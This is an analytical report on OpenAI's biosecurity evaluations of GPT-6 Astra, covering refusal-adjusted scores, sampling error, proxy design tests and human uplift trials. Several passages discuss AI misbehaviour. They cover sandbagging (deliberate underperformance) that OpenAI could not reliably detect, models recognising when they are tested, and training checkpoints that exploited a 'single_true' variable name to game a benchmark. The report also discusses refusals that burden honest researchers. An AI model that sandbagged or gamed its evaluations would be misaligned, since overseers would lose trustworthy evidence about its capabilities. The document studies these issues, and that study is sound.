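OpenAI's models sometimes give a "safe completion", which leaves out the risky part of the answer, instead of refusing outright. OpenAI uses automated probes to identify refusals and safe completions, and counts both as failures in the raw score and as successes in the adjusted score. These are the lowest and highest scores Astra could have got if it had answered everything. Both scores are above the threshold on virology and TroubleshootingBench, and both are below it on ProtocolQA. Only the tacit-knowledge result depends on how one counts these responses.

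On that test, a raw score of 63.33% corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60. The adjusted score of 90% corresponds to 54, so Astra must have refused or partly declined 16 questions and got the other 6 wrong. The two ways of correcting for refusals give similar results:

- counting them as successes, as OpenAI does: (38 + 16) / 60 = 90%
- leaving them out, as SecureBio does: 38 / (60 − 16) = 38 / 44 ≈ 86%

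Both put Astra above 80%. But to reach the threshold of 48 right answers without declining any questions, it would have had to answer correctly 10 of the 16 it declined. If it had done as well on those as on the rest of the test, it would have got about 14 right and passed comfortably. If it had guessed among the four options, it would have got about 4 right, for a total of 42, or 70%.

The first possibility seems much more likely, since a model usually refuses a question because the subject is sensitive, which has little to do with whether it knows the answer. OpenAI could have measured this directly with a helpful-only version of Astra. It had one and reports that version's scores on several of the tests for the Critical level, but for these four tests it relies on the adjustment.

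Refusals were less common on the other tests, at about 15% on TroubleshootingBench, 7% in virology and 4% on ProtocolQA. Excluding refusals would give scores of roughly 57%, 60% and 43%, and would not change any of the outcomes. The virology figure is close to the 57.8% that SecureBio found with a pre-release version of Astra.

Counting refusals as successes distorts comparisons between models, because training a model to be more careful makes it look more capable. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a TroubleshootingBench score of 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Astra's raw score was almost the same, at 48.44%, but its adjusted score was 63.46%. OpenAI warns about this effect and attributes the largest jumps mostly to safety training.

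The tacit-knowledge test shows the same effect. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had a raw score of 65% and an adjusted score of 83.8%. Astra's raw score was slightly lower, but its adjusted score was six points higher. Adjusted scores are therefore reasonable for deciding whether a model might be above a threshold, which is how OpenAI uses them, but they are a poor measure of progress between models.

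OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but that bound applies only to these questions in these runs. As with any capability test, better elicitation might produce a higher score.

### Sampling error on a 60-question test

A score on 60 questions is an estimate of how a model would do on all the similar questions that somebody might have written. A different set of 60 would have given a somewhat different result. If *p* is the proportion correct and *n* the number of questions, the usual formula for the standard error is

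√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.633 × 0.367 / 60) ≈ 0.062

The 95% margin is about twice this, or 12 percentage points either way, so Astra's raw score of 63% is compatible with an underlying rate from about 51% to 76%.

The margin of error matters most for the score that leaves out refusals. That score, 86%, is based on only 44 answers and has a margin of about 10 points, so its range of 76% to 97% includes the 80% threshold. Part of this error cancels in the comparison with the experts, because they answered the same questions and would also have scored lower on an unusually hard set. Even so, the six-point lead amounts to about three of the 44 answers.

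The same formula gives margins of about 5 points for the virology test, 9 for ProtocolQA and 8 for TroubleshootingBench. The virology result holds under any interpretation. The failure on ProtocolQA is less certain, because the adjusted score of 45% plus its margin just reaches 54%.

TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions come in groups of three about the same protocol, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may well get all three wrong. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would in effect have 52 questions and a margin of error of nearly 14 points, enough to put the raw score's lead over the threshold in doubt. The true margin is probably between that and the margin for 156 independent questions.

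OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals differently. It runs a model several times on each question and resamples those attempts, which measures how much the model's answers vary between runs. In the GPT-5.2 document, OpenAI warned that this method can understate uncertainty on very small tests because it does not fully account for variation between questions. A model that gave identical answers on every run would have an interval of zero width, however few questions there were. With 60 questions, the choice of questions probably causes more error than the model's inconsistency.

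### Why two tests may be retired

OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, the two tests that it thinks may be saturated. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.2 had an adjusted score of 83.33% in December 2025. The best score in the GPT-5.6 family, in July 2026, was 84.1%, from Terra, a cheaper model than Sol. Terra did worse than the older GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggested that the drop might be noise on a saturated test. Astra scored 90%, four questions more than GPT-5.2, and its additional refusals could account for the difference.

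OpenAI describes TroubleshootingBench as nearly saturated, even though Astra's raw score was below 50%, because scores have stopped rising. Sol did no better than GPT-5.5, and Astra's raw score was about the same as Sol's. Some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have faulty reference answers, in which case no model could score much higher. Or recent models may not have become better at this kind of troubleshooting. The test would then be working properly, and retiring it would remove evidence that progress in a relevant skill had stalled. OpenAI does not say how it distinguished the two explanations. Having a few of the original scientists recheck the questions that every model gets wrong would help show which is correct.

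The virology test is no more useful for the High decision, because every new model scores well above its threshold. If OpenAI retired the other two tests, it would be left with the virology test, which all its recent models pass, and ProtocolQA, which they all fail.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, still includes both TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA.

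### Why OpenAI calls the rating precautionary

After listing the three passes, OpenAI concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". This means OpenAI is applying the protections that a High model would need, but does not claim that Astra has been shown to help novices. Readers can easily miss this distinction, because the summary at the start of the same chapter simply says that Astra reaches the High level.

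The company had reasoned this way for more than a year. It treated ChatGPT agent as High, then GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 that year. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to. In July 2026 it rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, the first time the smaller and faster models in a family had received that rating in any category.

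OpenAI therefore started from a rating of High when it tested Astra. Its biology safeguards were already in place, and it had to decide whether to keep them. The four tests could hardly have given OpenAI a reason to remove them, because it publishes no rule for how many tests a model has to pass, and a model that passed only two would still have been above a strong specialist in virology. OpenAI would probably have needed a clear negative result from a wet-lab study to rate a new model lower.

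### Whether the rating is justified

The test results are weak evidence that Astra would help a novice cause severe harm. The tests used written questions and involved no novices. One of the three passes depends on 16 questions that Astra declined, and OpenAI doubts whether two of the tests Astra passed are still informative. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the previous model, GPT-5.6, could substantially help some people, including wet-lab experts with little computational experience, though it also found important limitations in the model's judgement and communication. Those experts are a different group from novices, because they already have the skills that OpenAI thinks novices lack.

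A critic could add that a rating with such a low bar has drawbacks. Working scientists wrote the questions on TroubleshootingBench about protocols from their own laboratories, and Astra declined to answer about 15% of them. Honest researchers presumably meet similar refusals. The rating also becomes less informative as more models receive it. If OpenAI calls every new model High, including the small ones, an official or customer can't tell from the label which models deserve the most attention.

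The argument for caution starts from the fact that omitting needed safeguards could do far more damage than adding unneeded ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards cost $1 billion in staff, computing and lost research, and that an attack would cause $200 billion of damage, which is within the range OpenAI counts as severe. The safeguards would be worth having if they reduced the probability of such an attack by more than half a percentage point. The real numbers are unknown, but the example shows why a developer can have good reason to act without believing that its model is probably dangerous. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes the company as saying that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding what level of safeguards is sufficient.

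Some of the burden on honest users is also avoidable, because OpenAI runs programmes that give trusted users access to sensitive capabilities it withholds from the general public. OpenAI can correct a mistaken High rating later, but it may not be able to undo the mistaken release of an unprotected model if somebody has used it in the meantime.

On balance, the case for keeping the safeguards is strong even though the evidence of danger is weak. The scores make it hard to argue that Astra lacks the relevant knowledge, which is enough to justify acting as a precaution before the evidence is complete. However, this approach gives a developer little incentive to gather the remaining evidence. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on the cusp in December 2025, and nine months later it was still waiting for wet-lab evidence that might settle the question.

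OpenAI also found that it could probably not reliably detect Astra underperforming on purpose, which makes precaution harder to apply to low scores than to high ones. This hardly affects the High rating, because three of the four results were already above their thresholds and a model can't fake the ability to answer difficult questions correctly. Deliberate underperformance could in principle have contributed to the low score on ProtocolQA, although OpenAI reports no sign that Astra held back there. The finding matters more for the conclusion that Astra is not Critical, which relies on Astra scoring below a set of thresholds.

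The next release raised the same concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again gives a High rating in biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted that scores on the High-level tests had slipped slightly and worried about deliberate underperformance, though he doubted that the new models deserved a Critical rating. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently and found mixed changes in biology but no marked improvement. A small decline is expected from noise on tests that no longer distinguish between models, but mild deliberate underperformance would look the same, so scores alone can't separate the two.

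## Testing biological design with harmless substitutes

OpenAI's Critical level in biology and chemistry covers new threats that a model might help an expert develop or might make by itself. Specialists could write both the questions and the answers for the novice-level tests behind Astra's High rating. Nobody can write an answer key for a new threat, because the only way to find out whether a design works is to build it, which would create the danger.

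OpenAI therefore asks the model to predict the results of experiments already done on harmless or low-risk systems. A researcher who can predict the effect of changing a protein or virus needs fewer failed experiments to reach a working design. OpenAI treats this skill as a proxy for the ability to produce dangerous biological designs. GPT-6 Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four such tests OpenAI used.

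### What Astra had to predict

| What the model predicts | Scoring | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of an altered gene-therapy vector | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | *R*² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of non-replicating virus particles into cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

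A gene-therapy vector is a modified virus that carries a working gene into a patient's cells. Researchers try to improve the vector by altering its outer shell, but many altered shells no longer package their cargo properly. Dyno Therapeutics developed the test, which gives the model 5,000 shell sequences with their measured packaging rates and asks it to predict the rates for another 1,100. The model can write and run programs and search the web.

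The score is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the predicted order with the measured one. If *n* is the number of items and *d*ᵢ is the difference between item *i*'s predicted and actual rank, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated order scores about 0. If someone predicts the finishing order of five runners but swaps two neighbouring pairs, four of the ranks are off by one and the score is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

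A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins, scores 0.288 on the vector test. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. With 1,100 sequences, the sampling error is about 0.05 either way, so Astra's shortfall is probably real. It is less clear why Astra did no better than Sol. The two models may be equally good at this task, or the 5,000 examples may contain too little information for anyone to do much better.

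The human-protein test uses measurements from Velocity Bio, a company that develops laboratory tests for drug discovery. It measured the activity of 411 versions of a well-studied protein, each with a single amino acid (one of the protein's building blocks) changed. The model sees the results for about half of them and predicts the rest, under three sets of conditions. If *y*ᵢ is a measured result, *ŷ*ᵢ the model's prediction and *ȳ* the average result, the score is

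*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

Predicting the average every time scores 0, and predicting every result exactly scores 1. Astra scored 0.40, which means its predictions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the results. Sol scored 0.30.

The cell-entry test uses an academic collaborator's measurements of how well the surface proteins of three little-known bat viruses let particles enter cells. The measurements covered 35 mammalian versions of the protein the viruses attach to. The particles could not reproduce, and the experiment introduced no new mutations. The model has to predict and rank the results OpenAI withheld. Astra scored 0.45 and Sol 0.43.

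The last test follows viruses that infect bacteria as they evolve alongside plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. Researchers sequenced both every day for 30 days. At each checkpoint, the model receives the data so far from one run of the experiment and rates how likely every possible mutation is to appear later. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the mutations that did appear:

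negative log-likelihood = −log(probability)

A model that gives high probabilities to the right mutations gets a low score. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the threshold of 9.40 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000. Astra's 12.58 corresponds to about 1 in 290,000, which is 24 times lower. Both probabilities are tiny because there are so many possible mutations.

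Refusals do not explain these results. For the three tests besides the gene-therapy one, OpenAI reports scores for both the ordinary Astra and a helpful-only version. The helpful-only version did slightly better on cell entry (0.45 against 0.42) and viral evolution (12.58 against 13.13, where lower is better), but worse on the human protein (0.35 against 0.40). If trained caution had lowered the ordinary model's scores much, the helpful-only version should have done clearly better on all three.

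### Why the data are unpublished

OpenAI introduced the human-protein, cell-entry and viral-evolution tests with Astra. All three use unpublished experiments, so a model cannot recall the results from its training data. This is a stronger defence against contamination than keeping the questions private, because the answer to a private question about established science may still be in a journal.

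*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares tests of this kind to CASP, the protein-structure prediction competition in which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold excelled. The same approach can test research judgement. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from a laboratory's records in drug discovery and genomics. Each task gives the model the records the scientists had when choosing their next experiment, but not what they chose. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the five models tested, meeting 40.8% of the marking criteria.

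A test built on unpublished data can still overlap with published work. Other scientists have published structures and activity measurements for the human protein in OpenAI's test, including some for mutated versions, so OpenAI kept the well-studied mutations out of the part that the model had to predict. Knowledge of the general scientific literature can still help the model, which is appropriate because an expert would use it too.

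The protection is also temporary. Academics normally want to publish their experiments, and once they do, later models may train on the results. OpenAI plans to refresh the datasets, but it can use only experiments that its collaborators have finished but not yet published. Those may not be the ones most closely related to the danger.

### Thresholds based on expert judgement

OpenAI took its High thresholds from specialists' scores on the same questions. The Critical thresholds have a weaker basis. OpenAI set the one for the gene-therapy test at 0.600 after consulting experts inside and outside the company. For the three newer tests, it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts about what score should cause concern. OpenAI says these thresholds are difficult to set and calls its approach preliminary.

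A survey can average out individual differences. Suppose 14 experts name thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of their average would be 0.15/√14, or about 0.04, which is small compared with Astra's shortfall of 0.30 on cell entry. But averaging can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, and nobody has yet been able to compare scores on these tests with a demonstrated ability to design a new threat. Even experts who know a great deal about proteins and viruses may therefore have little basis for choosing a threshold of 0.75 over 0.55.

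Because of laboratory error, repeating the same experiment would not reproduce the first results exactly, so a perfect score may be impossible. A threshold of 0.75 is demanding if a repeat would score 0.80, but much less so if it would score 0.98.

The viral-evolution threshold has some empirical support. OpenAI compared it with a baseline method that looks for mutations that recur across separate lines of the experiment, whether in the same gene, at the same position or as the exact same change. The baseline shows roughly what a well-informed statistical method can achieve. However, the model receives observations only from the line it is predicting, so part of Astra's shortfall may reflect missing data rather than a lack of biological understanding.

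### Two tests that OpenAI retired

OpenAI had begun to replace two of its older Critical tests before it evaluated Astra, but it reported their results one last time. Astra scored below the threshold on both, so replacing them did not change its rating.

In one test, the model received five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same part of a target and had to identify which of them actually did. The five were very similar, and AlphaFold 2 had rated them all as convincing, so the model couldn't just choose the one with the best computer prediction. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one candidate in each set worked. It had set the threshold at 30% after surveying 20 independent experts.

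Some versions of the model from partway through training inferred the missing fact, that exactly one candidate was correct, from a variable name in the software environment that contained "single_true". Five candidates that may each work or fail give 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so a model guessing at random would be right about 3% of the time. A model that knew exactly one was correct would guess right 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the way to the threshold, without knowing any biology.

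The final Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while Sol scored 7.6%. Zero is strange for a model that can do expert-level work in virology, especially since random choices would sometimes succeed. OpenAI does not explain the score, but Astra may have followed a consistently wrong strategy, such as always naming several candidates, so the score is poor evidence that Astra knows nothing about protein binding.

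In the other retired test, the model had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to particular transcription factors, which are proteins that help switch genes on and off. OpenAI compared the model's designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, on 550 tasks. Because Ledidi is simple and widely available, OpenAI had required the model to beat it 90% of the time. Astra won about 62 of the comparisons, or 11.27%.

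OpenAI scored each design with other AI models, mainly from the BPNet family, that predict how strongly a protein will bind to a DNA sequence, and nobody made the DNA to check the predictions. This is a problem because a design program that searches hard for a high score may find sequences that score well only because of the predictor's errors and would not work in a laboratory. OpenAI expected that, as models improved, it would become harder to tell whether a model was better at biology or just better at imitating BPNet's errors. Its newer tests avoid this problem by using real measurements as the answer key, but they test whether a model can predict results, not whether it can design anything.

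### Exploratory tests for GPT-6.2

Predicting results is only part of the Critical capability. The four tests do not measure creative ideation (coming up with a new idea), which OpenAI lists as another obstacle to developing a new threat. They also do not measure whether a model could complete the engineering process by itself. OpenAI began to explore both gaps with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new tests, all of which OpenAI calls exploratory.

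Bio-Probe measures whether a model can tell which hypotheses are worth testing. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public, from experiments they ran in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

Asking for a probability makes sense because a prediction saves work only if the researcher knows when to trust it. *SciPredict*, a benchmark that also asks models to predict experimental results, found that they were about as accurate overall as human experts but much worse at judging their own reliability. Even when the models reported very high confidence, they were right only about 20% of the time. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought impossible to answer without an experiment to about 80% on those they thought possible. A researcher who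 relied on such overconfident models would follow many false leads. Bio-Probe, however, is too small to measure accuracy precisely. If a model judged 70% of 21 hypotheses correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

EUREKA-Bench tests creativity more directly. The model must develop a new computational method for a biology problem, such as predicting a protein's stability or an enzyme's function. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts withheld results and grades its novelty separately. With a single score, a model that applied a standard method very well might look inventive, and one with an original idea that failed might look incapable. In the passages Turner quotes, OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The same unpredictability makes novelty hard to grade, and a grader must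 know the existing methods well enough to recognise a variation on one of them.

The third test, from Sequitur Research, examined whether GPT-6.2 Astra could work without human intervention once the run began. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design a two-stage check of its initial findings. The task represented several weeks of work and required the model to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data.

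A simulation is safe and easy to repeat, but it includes only the difficulties its designers thought to put in. Real samples spoil and instruments drift in ways that are hard to program. The simulated laboratory was also advanced and well equipped, so success there would be little evidence of what a model could do in an ordinary one. OpenAI has no threshold for this test yet. Experts could consider a score in their judgement, but it couldn't trigger a Critical rating by itself. The GPT-6.2 system card also puts informational assessments under a separate heading from the tests OpenAI uses to assess the Critical level.

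The company also had two pandemic specialists try to get new ideas from the model, but it withheld the specific findings. Mowshowitz reports small net progress over GPT-6 Astra on the established Critical tests.

### What failure on a substitute shows

OpenAI concluded from Astra's four scores that the model "does not need to be treated as Critical". This is a decision about safeguards, and it is more modest than a claim that Astra lacks the capability. But it assumes that a model able to design a new threat would also pass at least some of these tests, and OpenAI has not demonstrated that.

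The assumption is plausible. Predicting the effects of mutations and how a virus will evolve draws on knowledge that a designer would want. The tests also cover different molecules and come from different laboratories, so a model with a strong general understanding of biological design would be unlikely to fail them all. OpenAI argues that its human-protein test is easier than open-ended design, because the model sees half the results and each change involves a single amino acid, and that poor performance on it "may indicate limited Critical capabilities".

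But the skills these tests measure may not be strictly necessary. OpenAI justifies two of the tests by saying that good predictions could reduce trial and error. An expert who predicts poorly may still succeed by running more experiments, and a well-funded group could afford many. A model might also help without reaching an *R*² of 0.60 on a particular protein, by suggesting an approach, finding a neglected paper or writing the software to analyse the results.

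A simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that, before the tests, an official puts the chance that a model is Critical at 10%, and that a model below Critical would fail all four tests 95% of the time. If a Critical model would fail them all only 20% of the time, four failures reduce the chance to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

If a Critical model would fail all the tests 70% of the time, because they measure the wrong skills or use thresholds that are too high, the same scores reduce the chance only to about 7.6%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody has a confirmed Critical model to try the tests on.

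The four failures are not independent evidence either. All four tests require the model to turn data into numerical predictions, and the same team chose the tools and instructions. A weakness in that setup could lower every score.

*LabBench* gives an example of how a low score can hide ability. Reilly and colleagues found that models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, yet a one-sentence hint revealed that they had the relevant knowledge. This matters a great deal for the Critical level, which includes help given to an expert. An expert is the person most likely to misuse a model in this way and could supply the hint, whereas OpenAI's four tests measure what the model predicts without an expert's guidance.

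*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published a week after releasing GPT-6.2, offers more direct evidence that GPT-6 models can design working proteins. It reports that the models' designs bound to five different targets in laboratory tests, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. This was ordinary protein design, with no demonstrated connection to a new threat, and much of it concerned a later model than the one that scored zero on the retired binding test. Still, the results show that the GPT-6 family could do useful work on protein binding despite that zero.

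Extra training can change the result too. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a life-sciences model, trained further from GPT-5.5, that outperformed GPT-5.5 on beneficial biological tasks. OpenAI rated that model High but below Critical. It ran the same four prediction tests on the successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, as it lists in that model's system card. Testing a specialised model separately is sensible because a general model's low score does not show what it could do after more biological training.

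A helpful-only version of a model is willing to answer, but it can still deliberately answer badly. This concern grew with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Astra scored about the same as Sol or better on the three tests with published comparisons, so any deliberate underperformance would have hidden an improvement rather than caused an obvious decline.

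Astra is not very good at these four kinds of prediction, which makes a Critical capability less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution when the evidence of danger was incomplete, but it was less cautious about the Critical level, where it accepted incomplete evidence of safety as enough to keep Astra below it.

A mistake would have mattered more if Astra had been below Critical in every category. Because the model was already Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had encrypted its files, restricted access and monitored its use inside the company. Those measures also make it harder for someone to steal the model for biological purposes. They do less to prevent misuse by a customer with biological expertise, so OpenAI has to rely on its High-level biology safeguards for that.

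## Trials with people: does a model help a novice do more?

OpenAI's High level concerns what a novice could do with a model's help, but none of the four tests behind Astra's rating involved a novice. An uplift trial measures the effect of that help directly, by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Few such trials exist. In the more recent ones, people with a model often wrote better plans, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear improvement in finishing the work.

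### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign people to the groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the more technical or determined ones might pick the model, and their group would do better even if the model didn't help. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much of the remaining gap might be due to chance.

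The control group has the resources that people would ordinarily use, usually the internet without AI. In a 2023 exercise with no control group, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to help plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) object in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that no students did the same exercise with only the internet, so the result can't show what the chatbots added.

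The task also has to be safe, so researchers can ask participants for a written plan that nobody will carry out, or for laboratory work on something harmless that calls for similar skills. A plan can deal with the real danger, but nobody finds out whether it would work. Researchers can see whether laboratory work succeeds, but it involves a substitute for the real danger.

Few novices finish a difficult task, so researchers also record how far each person got. A cookery trial that counted only perfect soufflés might score both groups at zero, even if only one had learned to separate eggs. Ideally, the people marking the results don't know which group produced them.

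Trials can still go wrong in ways that medical trials rarely do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may secretly use a model, that people given a model may not use it, and that a company may update the model partway through. The first two problems usually shrink the measured difference between the groups, so a careless trial tends to understate how much a model helps.

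### Two planning studies from 2024

The American research institute RAND recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models to plan a biological attack. They worked in teams, some with only the internet and others with the internet and a language model. RAND had the plans scored, and the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report a *p*-value of 0.64 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

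Each team produced one shared plan, so RAND had only 15 plans to compare. If the teams were split about evenly, the difference between the two groups' averages would have had to exceed one standard deviation, the typical spread between teams, to be statistically significant. The study could therefore have detected only a large effect, and it tested only models from summer 2023.

In OpenAI's study, 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students answered written questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, specialists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. OpenAI tested several outcomes,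 which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so it required stronger evidence for each. This is good practice, but it makes a real effect easier to miss.

### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic ran a planning trial to help it decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had either Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric. Anthropic reports these results:

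| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Every participant made critical mistakes, but the gain with Opus 4 was much larger than any in the 2024 studies and is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among participants, the 38-point gap is about six times its standard error.

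Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but the company said this was too close to 2.8 for it to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That was reasonable with groups this small, because the ratio would have been 2.86 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%.

No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4. Ratios also depend heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 60%, the same 38-point gain would have given a ratio of only about 1.6.

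Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which adds defences against misuse for weapons and against theft by sophisticated non-state attackers. All its earlier models had used Level 2. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether the model's capabilities required Level 3, and that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found they didn't. The trial was one of several reasons for the decision. Another was that Deloitte's specialists had questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. The announcement led Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, to examine how well such evidence reflects real danger.

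The trial was unusual for its time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers in July, lists it as the only human uplift trial any of them had reported, although the list evidently omits OpenAI's study from the year before.

Anthropic says written trials are much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, which also involve tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. It said it had funded longer studies of practical skills.

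### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

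The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. They model the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Couriers shuffled the two groups' samples before handing them over, so the staff who assessed them couldn't tell which group each came from.

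The main outcome, which Active Site had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Models may have helped with individual tasks. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, at 79.7% compared with 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). But this was one of four individual tasks, and correcting for testing all four would raise that *p*-value to about 0.1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*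 sets a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims of this kind.

The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be. Someone who never starts a task is counted as missing every later step, so a modest early lead tends to carry through to the end. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

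The participants' accounts help explain why the effect was so small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with models asked an average of 23 questions a day but found the models less helpful as the eight weeks went on, while the control group grew more confident that models would have helped. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

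The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and hid the group assignments from assessors, which left less room for the industry's interests to affect the result.

### What a null result leaves open

Active Site found no significant difference in its main outcome, but the trial could easily have missed an important one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about

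1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With 75 people in each group and a success rate of 5% in both, this comes to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 75) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points either way. If models doubled the true success rate from 5% to 10%, the difference would be only five points, well within the margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling, a trial would need about 430 people in each group.

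The actual results have a similar range. People with models were 0.79 times as likely as people without them to complete the core tasks (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

The task was much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a trial with 75 people in each group would have been very likely to detect a gap that large. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% without models and 27% with them, which was also too high for both groups. The researchers calculated that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting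 a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers combined all the tasks in a single statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little and probably did not triple their chances at a typical task, which is a more useful conclusion than "no effect".

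Forecasts of biological risk still moved closer together after respondents saw the trial's result and each other's estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents associated a hypothetical future trial showing a fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people, so they evidently thought that much of the difficulty lies outside the laboratory tasks.

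### On paper and in the laboratory

The gap between written and practical work is clearer when the main studies appear side by side:

| Study | Participants | Task | People with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
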